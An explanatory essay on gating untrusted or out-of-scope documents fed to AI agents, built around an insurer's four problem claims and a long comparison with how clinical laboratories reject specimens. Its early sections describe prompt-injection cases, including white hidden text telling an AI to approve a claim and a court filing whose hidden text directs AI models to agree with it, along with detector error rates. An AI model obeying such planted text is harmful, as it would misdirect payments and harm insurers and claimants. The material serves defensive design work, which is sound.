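# Input Gatekeeping for AI Systems That Process Untrusted or Out-of-Scope Documents

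## What does it mean to refuse an input?

Input gatekeeping means checking documents, images and messages before an AI system relies on them. Insurers, employers and other organisations now feed AI systems large numbers of documents that outsiders wrote, such as claim forms, invoices, CVs and emails. Some are illegible, some are of a kind the system's builders didn't anticipate, and some contain lies or text meant to take control of the system. A *gate* is the check that decides whether the system processes an input, processes it with limits, sends it to a person or refuses it. Refusing an input means keeping its content from shaping any answer or action. An insurer may lose money or leak a customer's file if its gate passes a bad claim, but an honest claimant goes unpaid if the gate refuses a good one.

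The simplest place to find a gate is a document pipeline, a fixed series of processing steps. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* describes one. A customer uploads an invoice, text-recognition software extracts the words, and AI models check fields such as the invoice date and policy number against the policy. If the system is uncertain, the case goes to staff. Fully automated processing handled 49.7% of claims in German pet insurance in 2025.

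An *agent* has more freedom. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* describes it as a model with a set of tools and instructions, and gives processing a home insurance claim as an example of a suitable job. The model is a large language model (LLM), a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop in which an agent works. The agent receives the developer's standing instructions and the user's request. It may fetch background documents and reason about a plan. It then writes a tool call, such as "search the mailbox for this policy number", and other software executes the call. The result, called *tool output*, joins everything the model has already received, and the loop starts again. An email that the agent opens in the fifth round is therefore as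 much an input as the claim form that started the job.

### Where a gate sits

A gate can run before the model reads a document, after the model has read it but before an answer goes out, or before the agent acts. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, which documents a software library of such checks, describes separate "rails" for user messages, retrieved documents, tool calls and their results, and finished responses. The gate's position determines what information it has. Before the model reads the document, the gate has only the document itself. Afterward, it can compare a draft answer with the page that supposedly supports it. Just before a payment, it has the amount and the payee, so it can block a transfer to an unknown account regardless of what text led the model to propose it.

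Developers can easily leave some inputs unchecked. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, input checks in its agent toolkit run only for the first agent in a chain, and output checks only for the agent that writes the final answer. If a second agent downloads an attachment halfway through, the input check doesn't cover it. OpenAI advises developers to put validation next to the tool that creates the side effect. A check can also run in parallel with the main agent to save time, but then the agent starts work before the check finishes.

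### One insurer, four documents

Suppose an insurer runs an agent that handles home and motor claims. The agent can open attachments, look up policies, write to claimants and make small payments. Four documents arrive on the same morning:

- a repair invoice, photographed so badly that the total is a smear;
- a tax form, sharp and genuine, of a type on which nobody ever tested the agent;
- a claim form with a line of white text on a white background, telling any AI system to approve the claim;
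- a tidy claim for a burst pipe that really did burst, with the ruined furniture priced at twice its value.

All four are *untrusted documents*, because someone the insurer does not vouch for wrote them or could have altered them. An honest claimant's documents are untrusted too, because the term describes only who had access to them.

The blurred invoice requires a legibility test, which needs no knowledge of insurance. The test must run on the image or on the recognition software's confidence scores, because text recognition can turn a smear into a plausible "£840", and the extracted text alone would contain no sign of the error.

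The tax form would pass any legibility test, so the decision to accept it should depend on whether the insurer has evidence that its agent handles such forms correctly. Another insurer that had tested its agent on the same form could reasonably accept it. The gate therefore needs some record or model of what the system can handle. The invoice and the tax form are both *out-of-scope documents*, meaning documents of a kind or quality that the builders did not design or test the system to handle.

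The claim form with the white text is an *injected document*, one containing text meant to make an AI system follow the author's instructions instead of the user's. EDRM's *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection* (2026) quotes a court's finding that a plaintiff's filing "contains hidden text set in tiny-point type and colored white", directing any AI model to agree with the filing. 404 Media's *Person hides prompt injection in legal filing* recounts that a human at the Connecticut court noticed the text, and that the court does not use AI to process documents, so there was no AI system there for the text to influence.

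Hiring data give a better idea of how common hidden injections are. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined 196,682 résumés from the recruitment software company hireEZ and detected hidden injections in about 1%. More than 90% of those contained concealed data, such as lists of skills in background-coloured type, rather than instructions. A gate that searches for commands would miss most of them, but one that compares the visible page with the machine-extracted text might catch both kinds.

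The inflated furniture claim is the hardest of the four, because nothing about the document is defective. It has to be checked against outside evidence, such as price lists, earlier claims or weather records. Aviva, a British insurer, detected more than 18,400 suspect claims worth £233m in 2025. Aviva (2026) reports growing use of AI-generated images and manipulated documents, and more exaggeration in otherwise genuine claims. Those totals cover only the claims Aviva suspected, and nobody has a matching figure for those it paid without noticing a problem.

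### Why a model can take a document's words for an order

A person reading the white text would know that it came from the claimant, but a language model can't identify the source as reliably. It receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the claim form as one long sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) explains that the same layers of the network process the whole sequence, with no hard boundary between instructions and data.

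Ordinary software can enforce a boundary between instructions and data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, uses databases as a comparison. Attackers used to type database commands into web forms, and some databases executed them. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which fix in advance which part is command and which part is data, so that the database engine can never execute the data. Language models lack this boundary. Inside a model, David C writes, "there is only ever 'next token'". In *indirect prompt injection*, an attacker with no access to the system exploits this by planting text in something the system will later process, and the model treats the text as an instruction.

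Developers label the parts of the sequence and train models to respect the labels, which helps to some extent. However, *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models infer who is speaking largely from how a passage sounds, even when the label contradicts it.

Models can also confuse a user's words with a document's when there is no attacker. *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?* (Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah, 2026) uses 300 editing tasks in which a user pastes in a text and then types a stray remark below it. When only a line break separated the two, 20 models worked the remark into the edited text in 7.7% to 66.7% of cases. One turned "I barely slept last night" into part of a revised technical question. Markers around the pasted text cut the rate significantly in 19 models, from 19% to 2% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 32% to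 11.7% for GPT-5.6-sol. Adding an instruction to leave out anything beyond the markers brought both of those rates to zero. These results suggest that the boundary between user and document is weak even without an attack. They do not measure how often an attack would work, because the models took the user's words for the document's, which is the reverse of injection.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention is impossible, even with better training, where instructions and data share one representation and nothing enforces a separation between them. Because the proof assumes no enforced separation, it does not rule out protection outside the model, such as a fixed payment limit in ordinary code.

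An injection can also be present and fail. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* distinguishes an injection's presence from its success, and a gate's designer has to do the same. A check on the incoming claim form looks for planted text. A check on the outgoing payment can catch the damage if the text worked, but will find nothing to stop if the model ignored it.

### Four outcomes and four numbers

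Once the insurer has settled which documents it ought to refuse, every decision to accept or refuse falls into one of four cells.

| | The gate accepts | The gate refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable document | Correct acceptance: the agent processes an honest, readable claim | False rejection: an honest claimant has to start again |
| Bad document | False acceptance: the agent acts on the white text or the smeared total | Correct rejection: the document never influences a payment |

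The *base rate* is the share of all inputs that are bad. The *detection rate*, or true-positive rate, is the share of bad inputs that the gate flags (correct rejections). The *false-positive rate* is the share of acceptable inputs that it flags (false rejections). Many gates score each input and flag those above a *threshold*. Lowering the threshold catches more bad inputs but also flags more acceptable ones, so the right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

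The trade-off between blocking harmless inputs and missing malicious ones can be severe. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) ran detectors of planted instructions on tool outputs from AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents. One detector, PIGuard, gave the harmless message "Password updated." its maximum score of 1.00. At its default threshold, it flagged 29.5% of harmless outputs, which would have blocked 59.8% of tasks, since a task usually involves several outputs and a single flag can stop it. With the threshold moved so that it flagged only 1% of harmless outputs, PIGuard caught 2.1% of the injected ones. No threshold would make it a usable gate for an insurer handling outputs like these.

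When injections are rare, even a good detector can stop more acceptable documents than bad ones. The best detector in Liu's main AgentDojo comparison, Horizon-Labs, caught 82.2% of injections at a 1% false-positive rate. Suppose it performed equally well on 10,000 insurance claims, of which 1% carry injections, roughly the proportion in the hireEZ résumés. It would catch 82 of the 100 claims with injections but also flag 99 of the 9,900 without them, so more than half of the claims it stopped would be acceptable.

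### Between accepting and refusing

With numbers like those, an insurer has good reason not to treat every flag as a final no. It has at least six other options:

- Accept with a warning. The agent processes the tax form, and a note on the file records that nobody has tested this form type.
- Use only part. The agent takes the policy number from the blurred invoice and leaves the total blank.
- Repair. Software sharpens the scan, or strips out text that does not appear on the visible page.
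- Quarantine. The document goes somewhere no agent can open it until someone has examined it.
- Ask for a new copy, or for the original file.
- Pass it to a person.

The ways of refusing an input are not interchangeable. Requesting a new copy fixes a blurred document but not inflated furniture prices, since the claimant will send the same figures again. Using only part of a document is more contentious. Wang and colleagues reviewed 41 defences against prompt injection and found only six that work on individual segments of text or anything finer. Eight reject the whole job when they detect an attack, which Wang and colleagues criticise for discarding the harmless parts of the task. Aviva, however, describes entire claims being rejected once fraud is discovered, including the parts for genuine damage. Both positions make sense given who wrote the bad part. A claimant who doubles the price of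 a sofa has given the insurer a reason to distrust the rest of the claim, but a customer who forwards an email thread in which a stranger planted a line has done nothing wrong, so rejecting the whole thread punishes the wrong person.

Insurers most visibly rely on the option of passing a case to a person. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes Project Nemo, the Australian system for spoiled-food claims, in which seven AI agents check matters such as coverage, the weather and signs of fraud, and a human then makes the payment decision. Allianz also sends potential rejections to experienced claims handlers. The handler needs to see what the machine received, though, because someone who opens the claim form on a screen will not see white text on a white page.

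Human review also needs a rule for when nobody answers. In OpenAI's toolkit, the run pauses, stores its state and resumes once someone approves or rejects the action. For cybersecurity work, its documentation recommends failing closed, which means blocking the action if the review times out. That is sensible for an agent about to delete files, but applied to household insurance claims, it would block honest customers' claims whenever the insurer's reviewers fell behind.

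### The comparison with clinical laboratories

Hospital laboratories have faced a version of this problem for much longer, with blood samples instead of documents. They check large numbers of specimens against written criteria: whether the label matches the request, whether the tube is the right type, whether there is enough blood, and whether it has clotted. They also check for *haemolysis*, the bursting of red blood cells, which distorts some test results and leaves others usable. Staff record each refusal and the reason for it, so laboratories can count how often they reject specimens and study the errors that follow. Some responses fall between acceptance and refusal. A laboratory may withhold the potassium result from a haemolysed sample and report the rest, or ask the ward to draw fresh blood.

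The main difference is that people rarely tamper with specimens to deceive the laboratory, though some dilute a urine sample before a drug test. A haemolysed tube looks the same whether or not the laboratory has published its criteria, but a claimant whose white text fails can reword it and try again. Liu treats the detection rates above as upper bounds because an attacker who studied a particular detector would lower them. The laboratory's experience therefore applies best to the blurred invoice and the untested tax form, and least well to the claims from people trying to get past the gate.

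## How do clinical laboratories decide which specimens to reject, and how often do they err?

A hospital laboratory checks a blood tube more than once because some faults are visible on arrival and others appear only after processing. Sonmez, Yıldız and colleagues describe the routine at a 600-bed hospital in Ankara in *Preanalytical Phase Errors* (2020). Reception staff check the patient's identification, the type of tube and how full it is. Within ten minutes they spin the accepted tubes in a centrifuge, which separates the cells from the liquid. Operators then compare the liquid with colour charts to look for haemolysis and fat, and search for clots. A tube can pass at reception and fail after it is spun, much as a photographed invoice can pass a file-type check and fail when software tries to read the total.

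### What staff check when a specimen arrives

A specimen's label has to match the request. *Specimen Rejection Policy* (2021), from the American hospital group Munson Healthcare, classes a specimen as mislabelled if the name is missing or misspelt, if the second identifier is wrong, or if the tube and the request form disagree. Staff reject mislabelled specimens unless they can't be collected again. If the tube and request form agree but one identifier differs from the patient's older records, or if the collection time is missing, someone can keep the specimen from being rejected by filling in a form. These checks rely on written information, so they can't show that the blood came from the person named on the tube.

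Tubes also contain different additives for different tests. Those for blood counts contain EDTA and those for clotting tests contain citrate, both of which stop blood from clotting. Most chemistry tests use serum, the liquid left after blood has clotted, and their tubes often contain a gel that separates the serum from the cells. If a nurse draws blood into the wrong tube, the wrong additive mixes with the blood and nobody can remove it.

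EDTA and citrate tubes contain a fixed amount of additive, so a half-filled tube has too much additive for its blood. *An Overview of Complete Blood Count Sample Rejection Rates* (Noor, Imran and colleagues, 2023) gives the manufacturer's minimum fill as 90% of the nominal volume, or 2.7 ml in a 3 ml tube. A half-filled gel tube is less of a problem because it may still yield enough serum for the tests.

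Clots matter in EDTA and citrate tubes because the blood in them should have stayed liquid. Staff can see large clots, but Noor and colleagues note that very small ones are harder to find. *Can Time Determine Preanalytical Quality?* (Dündar, Özbek and colleagues, 2026) describes an Istanbul hospital where technicians look for clots before testing and the analysers have detectors for clots the technicians miss.

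A specimen can also be too old or too warm by the time it arrives. Noor and colleagues' laboratory in Lahore receives blood from all over Pakistan, and it rejected specimens most often because they had changed during delayed transport. The Istanbul hospital sends most tubes through pneumatic pipes. Three times a day, its staff compare the computer's list with the tubes that have arrived, in case any are still in the pipes.

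### What the rules require

American laboratories work under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA). The federal rule, eCFR's *Specimen submission, handling, and referral*, requires each laboratory to write and follow policies on labelling, storage, transport, and "specimen acceptability and rejection". Staff must also record when each specimen arrives. A companion rule, eCFR's *Procedure manual*, requires the rejection criteria to be in a manual that staff have at hand. The specimen rule sets no numerical thresholds, so each laboratory decides how full a tube must be or how much haemolysis is too much.

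ISO 15189:2022, the international standard for medical laboratories, covers exceptions in more detail. According to training slides from European Accreditation (2023), it requires laboratories to have a process that considers the patient's best interests when a sample has been compromised. A laboratory that accepts such a sample because it is clinically critical or irreplaceable must first weigh the risk to the patient. The final report must then state the problem and, where applicable, advise caution about the results it could affect.

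ISO (2022) requires reports on all samples, not only rare ones, to include comments, when applicable, on any sample quality that can compromise a result's clinical value. UKAS (2023), the British accreditation body, bases its policy on the same requirement. ISO also regulates software that selects and releases results without a person. The laboratory must validate the software's criteria before use and check them again after changes that could affect patients. It must also be able to identify which results the software held back for manual review, and to suspend the automation quickly. NATA's *ISO 15189:2022 Gap Analysis* (2023), from the Australian accreditation body, classes the clause on this software as an editorial change from the 2012 edition, so laboratories have automated part of their checking under similar rules for years.

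Accreditation does not ensure that a laboratory performs a particular check. *European survey on preanalytical sample handling* (Cadamuro, Lippi and colleagues, 2019) received 1,405 responses from 37 countries. Among laboratories that monitored errors made before testing, 8.2% of those accredited under ISO 15189 did not check for haemolysis, jaundice pigment or fat, compared with 8.6% of those with no accreditation. Many of the laboratories that did not check were small or mainly handled other kinds of sample, so the omission was reasonable for some of them.

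### Specimens that nobody can collect again

A nurse can usually draw more blood, but replacing spinal fluid means putting another needle into the patient's back. Munson Healthcare therefore keeps a list of irretrievable specimens, which includes spinal fluid, bone marrow, amniotic fluid and surgical tissue. The list also includes specimens that had to be collected at a particular time, such as a culture taken before the patient started antibiotics or blood drawn at a set point after a dose of a test hormone.

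Staff may test a faulty specimen that is irretrievable once someone completes a "Specimen Problem Resolution Form". If a specimen isn't on the list of irretrievable specimens, the doctor can ask a pathologist to declare it irretrievable. This is an *override*, a procedure for getting a refused input processed after all. Rejected specimens stay in a designated area for at least a full day, which leaves time to investigate and request an override.

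The policy allows no override for the blood bank. If a specimen has any labelling or quality fault, staff must collect another, because a mix-up could lead to a transfusion of incompatible blood. The two rules differ because a flawed spinal-fluid result with a warning may be better than no result, whereas a blood group with a warning is of little use to anyone about to give a transfusion. Insurers also handle documents that cannot be replaced, such as the only photograph of a room before builders gutted it.

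### Why one tube needs several thresholds

Haemolysis, the bursting of red blood cells, shows why a laboratory often shouldn't accept or reject a tube as a whole. *A Reference chart for clinical biochemical tests of hemolyzed serum samples* (Ni, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) gives a potassium concentration of about 150 millimoles per litre inside red blood cells, against a normal range of 3.5 to 5.5 in serum. If the contents of burst cells make up 1% of the serum, they add about 150 × 0.01 = 1.5 millimoles per litre. A healthy 4.5 would then read as 6.0, and a doctor might treat an excess of potassium that the patient doesn't have. The same error can hide an illness, since a dangerously low 2.5 would read as a normal 4.0.

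Haemolysis may barely change other results from the same tube. Ni and colleagues added measured amounts of burst red cells to serum from 20 people and repeated a range of common tests. In one person's serum at 1% haemolysis, the liver enzyme ALT fell from 43.1 to 41.1 units per litre, too little to matter. Lactate dehydrogenase, an enzyme that red cells also contain, changed enough to mislead. A laboratory can therefore report the ALT from such a tube while withholding the potassium.

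Haemolysis also affects some clotting tests more often than others. Novelli, Vidali and colleagues (2018), in *A collaborative study by the Working Group on Hemostasis and Thrombosis*, collected haemolysed samples from 15 Italian hospital laboratories, each paired with a clean sample taken from the same patient within four hours. For the aPTT, a measure of clotting time, the two results differed by more than measurement error and normal variation in the body would explain in 36.1% of 269 pairs. This happened in only 7.4% of pairs for the prothrombin time, another measure of clotting time, which doctors use to adjust doses of drugs such as warfarin.

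Novelli and colleagues conclude that laboratories can accept haemolysed samples for prothrombin time, although British guidelines recommend rejecting them regardless of the degree of haemolysis. However, in four of the 269 pairs of samples, the two prothrombin results fell more than one treatment band apart, which could change a major decision. Some of these differences may reflect real changes in the patients between the two samples.

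When a sample is haemolysed, most European laboratories withhold only the affected results. Of the 1,160 laboratories in Cadamuro and colleagues' survey that checked for haemolysis, jaundice pigment or fat, 77% did this, 14% released all results with a general warning, 7.4% rejected the entire sample, and 1.2% released all results without comment. Cadamuro and colleagues argue that rejecting a partly measurable sample can harm a patient in the same way as releasing a distorted result without a warning.

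Laboratories agree much less about where to set the limit. A small proportion applied a single cut-off to every test, and those cut-offs ranged from 0.1 to 1 gram per litre of free haemoglobin, the red pigment that burst cells release. Some laboratories would therefore reject tubes with much less haemolysis than others accept, though differences between instruments may explain part of the range. More than half of the laboratories used the manufacturer's test-specific limits, and about 60% of those laboratories had not verified any of them. A manufacturer may set the limit at the level of haemolysis that shifts a result by 10%, whether or not that shift would change a patient's treatment.

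Doctors know which shifts would alter treatment, but only 28% of laboratories had set their acceptance policies together with them.

Ni and colleagues suggest correcting some results instead of withholding them. They offer formulas for subtracting the roughly predictable amount that burst cells add, mainly for emergencies in which nobody can draw more blood. In the European survey, 89% of laboratories never made such corrections. The formulas are based on only 20 samples and one set of machines. They have no counterpart in clotting tests, where Novelli and colleagues found no correlation between the amount of free haemoglobin and the size of the error.

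### How often laboratories reject specimens

Published rejection rates run from about one specimen in a thousand to one in twenty. At the low end, *Evaluation of pre-analytical specimen rejection using Six Sigma metrics* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) covers three years of samples at a Tianjin hospital specialising in brain conditions. For *Haematology specimen acceptability*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2018) asked Chinese hospital laboratories to register every haematology tube they rejected in July 2017, and 580 sent usable data. The table compares these two counts with those from Istanbul and Lahore.

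| Where and when | Specimens received | Rejected | Rate | Most common reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tianjin hospital, 2021–2023 | 2,068,074 samples, excluding COVID-19 tests | 2,214 | 0.107% | Clotted (67%) |
| Chinese national survey, July 2017 | 10,181,036 haematology tubes | 11,447 | 0.11% | Clotted (57%) |
| Istanbul hospital, 2024–2025 | 552,450 blood and urine specimens | 4,365 | 0.79% | Haemolysed (47.5%) |
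| Lahore laboratory, June–October 2021 | 231,008 blood-count samples | 11,897 | 5.15% | Delayed transport (19%) |

Spain's laboratory society runs a voluntary quality programme that counts rejections differently. *Evaluation of 18 quality indicators from the external quality assurance preanalytical programme* (Caballero, Gómez-Rioja and colleagues, 2022) reports medians for the programme's participants, which numbered 72 in 2018–2019. At the median laboratory, rejected serum tubes equalled 0.85% of creatinine tests, rejected EDTA tubes 0.52% of blood counts, and rejected citrate tubes 1.89% of prothrombin tests. Total rejections equalled 2.18% of requests, but one request can cover several tubes, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the others.

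### Why a low rate is not a good mark

A rejection rate mixes together the quality of what arrives and the quality of the checking. If *b* is the base rate of bad specimens, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate, then

rejection rate = *b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*.

Suppose two laboratories never reject a good specimen, so *f* is zero. At the first, 2% of incoming specimens are bad, and the laboratory catches a quarter of them. At the second, 0.5% are bad, and the laboratory catches them all. Both report a rejection rate of 0.5%, although the first let through three bad specimens for every one it caught.

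Cheng and colleagues nevertheless present their 0.107% rejection rate as evidence of superior quality, comparing it with an average of 0.3% in an earlier study of 78 laboratories. That claim is open to doubt because technologists at the Tianjin hospital judged haemolysis by eye and rejected only 117 samples as haemolysed or fatty in three years. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the visual checks may have missed mild and moderate cases.

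Much of the gap between laboratories comes from what they look for and what they count. Lahore's overall rate is 48 times Tianjin's, yet their rates for clotted blood alone are close. Clots led to rejection of 0.20% of blood-count samples in Lahore and 0.17% of tubes with an anticoagulant in Tianjin. The Spanish median for clotted EDTA tubes was 0.16%. (Noor and colleagues' discussion gives clots a larger share of Lahore's rejections than their table does. The larger share would raise the Lahore figure to about 0.7%, roughly four times Tianjin's, which is still far smaller than the overall gap.) Lahore's higher overall rate comes mainly from late arrivals, wrong records, diluted blood and wrong tubes. A laboratory that receives samples from across a country has more of some of these problems than one that serves a single hospital.

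Definitions of rejection also vary. The Spanish programme counts a rejection when even one result can't be reported. It includes specimens that never arrived but excludes emergency samples. Tianjin's total includes 139 cancelled requests. In Istanbul, staff rejected tubes with visible haemolysis. When only the analyser detected it, they reported the results with a comment, so those tubes aren't counted as rejections.

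Better detection can make a laboratory look worse by increasing the number of specimens it rejects. Rejections of haemolysed citrate tubes in Spain rose from 2014–2017 to 2018–2019, and Caballero and colleagues suggest that newer analysers may have detected more haemolysed samples.

Better record-keeping can also raise a laboratory's reported rejection rate. Nearly half of the laboratories in the Chinese survey recorded rejections only on paper, and some told Ye and colleagues that they didn't believe all rejected tubes had been written down. The nine laboratories with no rejection criteria had a median rejection rate of 0.04%, compared with 0.09% for the rest. With so few laboratories, that difference could be due to chance, but laboratories may also reject fewer specimens when they have no criteria for rejecting them.

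The mix of patients can affect the rejection rate more than any other factor. At the Tianjin hospital, staff rejected 0.004% of outpatient samples (20 of 544,980) but 0.43% of samples from one neurosurgery ward, more than a hundred times the outpatient rate, even though the same technologists applied the same criteria to both. Very sick patients are harder to draw blood from, and ward staff often do it in a hurry.

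Dündar and colleagues' analysis by time of day shows how the mix of patients can distort comparisons of rejection rates. In Istanbul, the rate was 1.98% between 04:00 and 08:00 and 0.45% between 08:00 and noon. Outpatients supplied only 17% of the early specimens but 82% of the late-morning ones, so tired night staff need not explain the whole gap. Adjusting for department reduced the early risk from more than four times the late-morning risk to 1.63 times.

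Even that excess was concentrated in intensive care, where the rejection rate reached 5.13% in the early period. The emergency department had a lower rate in that period than later in the morning. Some of the intensive-care peak may also come from the hospital logging rejections by the hour staff processed them. Intensive care sent most of its specimens just before 04:00, so a short delay would put rejections in the next period while the specimens themselves were still counted in the earlier one.

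### What the records miss

Rejection records contain only the faults that someone noticed and recorded. To find the others, someone has to inspect the specimens that the laboratory accepted. Sonmez and colleagues did something close to this in Ankara. For one week, observers watched 73 nurses draw blood from 337 patients into 1,347 tubes, examined the tubes, and compared their findings with the laboratory's records for the same week.

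The observers found the wrong fill volume in 14.9% of tubes (201 of 1,347), while the records showed it in 0.14% (5 of 3,376). If the observed tubes were typical, the laboratory rejected about one misfilled tube in a hundred. The 14.9% may be too low, because it appears to include gel tubes only if they were less than half full. Adding the other underfilled gel tubes would raise it to about a third of all observed tubes.

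Many of those gel tubes probably held enough serum to test, so most of the gap may have been harmless. Fill volume matters more for citrate tubes, because the ratio of blood to additive affects the result. Observers found 28 misfilled citrate tubes out of 143, more than five times the number of fill-volume rejections the laboratory recorded for all tube types that week.

The observers also found haemolysis in 2.24% of the tubes they checked, but the records contained no rejection for it among 1,525 samples that week. The observers counted only tubes with more than 2 grams of free haemoglobin per litre, twice the highest single cut-off in the European survey.

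For clotted samples, by contrast, the observed rate was lower than the recorded one. Observers found 2 among 376 samples (0.53%), while the records listed 8 among 576 (1.39%, although Sonmez and colleagues print 1.55%). They suggest that the difference may be random, or that staff grew more alert with observers present. Chance is enough to explain a difference between such small counts. Neither the observations nor the records included any misidentified samples.

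Data from one week in one hospital can't establish how much other laboratories miss. Sonmez and colleagues cite an earlier study of three wards that found no significant difference between an observation period and the longer period around it. But the Ankara figures show that a laboratory can have written criteria, staff assigned to apply them and a very low rejection rate, and still accept most of the tubes that break one of its rules. An insurer could check its own gate similarly by having people examine a random sample of accepted documents.

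Surveying staff is easier than observing specimens directly, but it measures how often staff think errors occur. Schneitler, Schneitler and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the gap in One Health*, surveyed 372 people who receive samples in German-speaking human and veterinary microbiology laboratories. The main professional groups estimated, on average, that 14.8% to 18.5% of samples came with the wrong request and that about 3% were unusable. At least one respondent estimated that every sample had the wrong request.

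These numbers are respondents' impressions, and the survey did not specify a time period. Volunteers recruited one another through professional networks, so people already concerned about sample quality may have been the most likely to answer. Schneitler and colleagues warn that the groups could agree because they share the same biases. They also explain that microbiologists find it harder than chemists to decide whether to reject a specimen, because a clot in a blood-count tube is easy to see, but there is usually no known minimum number of bacteria that a swab must contain to be useful.

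### Checking by eye and by machine

Laboratories can judge haemolysis by the colour of the liquid or have an analyser measure it with light. In the European survey, 43% used an analyser, 30% checked by eye and 28% did both. Only 29% of the laboratories that checked by eye used a standard colour scale. In the rest, each staff member used their own judgement, and mostly sorted tubes into "haemolysed" or "non-haemolysed".

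Novelli and colleagues tested how well people grade samples using a visual scale. Two technicians independently assigned each of the haemolysed Italian samples one of nine grades by comparing it with photographs, and an analyser then measured the same samples. The researchers measured agreement with weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses and equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.85 between the two technicians, but only 0.62 and 0.65 between each technician and the analyser.

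The technicians agreed with each other partly because they made the same mistakes. They placed 22% and 19% of the samples in the mild range (0.31 to 0.60 grams per litre), while the analyser placed 2% there. Each also put about 9% above 10 grams per litre, compared with the analyser's 2.6%. A laboratory that only compared its technicians with each other would have been satisfied with their agreement of 0.85. Designers of any input gate make the same mistake if they treat agreement between two human reviewers as proof that both are right.

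The Italian study can't be used to estimate how many haemolysed tubes people overlook, because its haemolysed group included only samples that someone had already spotted. However, when the central laboratory rechecked roughly 270 supposedly clean replacement samples, it found that five were haemolysed, which suggests that some are missed.

Cadamuro and colleagues report that people can hardly see haemolysis below 0.3 grams of free haemoglobin per litre, a level that already distorts results for lactate dehydrogenase and some other tests. They want analysers to replace visual checks wherever possible. Ni and colleagues defend visual checks for smaller and rural hospitals, which may have no analyser that measures haemolysis. They also point out that an analyser gives its reading only after someone has loaded the sample, while their colour chart lets staff decide beforehand whether to reject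 it. The chart is a reasonable second best for tests that tolerate slight haemolysis, but not for tests that are distorted by haemolysis too faint to see.

The analyser also needs checking, because instruments from different makers give different readings for haemolysis. In a survey of European laboratories, only a quarter of those with automated checks regularly ran control samples to see whether the readings were right. At the time, nobody sold control samples for this purpose.

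## What does rejecting a specimen cost, and do laboratories reject too many?

Stricter checks catch more faulty specimens, but more patients then have blood drawn twice or go without a result. *Over-rejection* means rejecting specimens so readily that false rejections do more harm than the checks prevent. Laboratories seldom know whether they over-reject, because they usually don't test the specimens they reject. A few studies have followed what happened after specimens were rejected, and whether laboratories reject too many depends on the test, the patient and how hard it is to collect another specimen.

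### Delays and abandoned tests

Karcher and Lehman (2014), in *Clinical consequences of specimen rejection*, studied 78 institutions for the College of American Pathologists. Each institution tracked the blood and urine specimens that its chemistry and haematology laboratories rejected, for six weeks or until it had recorded 80 rejections. Paxton (2012), in *Specimen rejection*, reports that the laboratories rejected 4,783 of the 2,054,702 specimens logged, or 0.23%. Labelling problems accounted for 7.6% of the rejections, and unsuitable or inadequate specimens for the rest.

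Rejecting a specimen delayed the result by a median of 65 minutes. The median was nearly an hour for urgent tests, when a doctor might be waiting to decide on a transfusion, and 90 minutes for other tests. Collecting another specimen can also harm the patient. Another needle can cause bruising and, uncommonly, nerve damage that hurts for months. When nurses draw blood through a line already in the vein, most hospitals have them discard the first 5 ml, which adds to the blood loss of very sick patients. A repeat urine sample may require another catheter, which can carry bacteria into the bladder.

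Karcher and Lehman expected delays but were surprised by how often no replacement came. In 21% of rejections, or about 1,000 cases, the laboratory had received no new or corrected specimen after six hours, either because it hadn't asked for one or because the ward hadn't sent one.

Many of these tests may have been unnecessary. Lehman told Paxton that doctors often order a blood count every morning for admitted patients and may not mind missing one. Six hours is also a short window, since a ward might wait for the next round of blood collection. Wards abandoned non-urgent tests more often than urgent ones, which is consistent with both explanations. However, they abandoned more tests when the laboratory reported a rejection without asking for another specimen, so a poorly worded message, which is easy to fix, may have caused some of the lost results.

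The Chinese haematology survey by Ye and colleagues recorded far fewer abandoned tests. Laboratories asked for a fresh specimen in 83.6% of rejections and classed 2.6% as abandoned, but the results don't show how many of the requested specimens arrived. The median delay was 81 minutes for inpatients, 57 for outpatients and 43 for emergency patients.

### When repair is worse than refusal

If the only fault is the label, a nurse can correct it so the patient doesn't need another blood draw. In the American study, 45% of institutions let staff relabel blood specimens and 37% let them relabel urine specimens. 39% of the relabelled specimens turned out to be from the wrong patient.

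That percentage comes from a small number of specimens, because labelling faults led to only about 360 rejections in the whole study and staff relabelled only some of those. The true rate could be well below 39% and still be alarming. A high rate is also plausible, because a wrong label is often the first sign that someone has confused two patients. Karcher gives the example of a nurse who has just left one patient's room and is wrongly certain whose blood is in the tube. If that nurse corrects the label, they rely on the same mistaken memory.

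Relabelling also hides the error. Once the tube's label matches the request form, the tube passes every later check, and the result goes into the wrong patient's record with no warning. At the rate in the study, relabelling 100 tubes would put 39 results in the wrong records. Rejecting them would mean up to 100 repeat collections and a delay of about an hour for each. An insurer's agent takes a similar risk when it fills in a missing policy number by guessing from the claimant's surname.

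Institutions that allowed relabelling didn't have significantly shorter delays. Lehman suggests that a nurse often finds it easier to draw new blood than to walk to the laboratory and correct a tube. He also sees a drawback in banning all corrections, because a nurse would have to go back to the patient over one wrong letter in a name. Karcher would allow corrections on blood and urine only for trivial defects, such as a slight misspelling or a minor date error, but would let staff relabel spinal fluid and brain biopsies under strict conditions.

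### Repeating a potassium test

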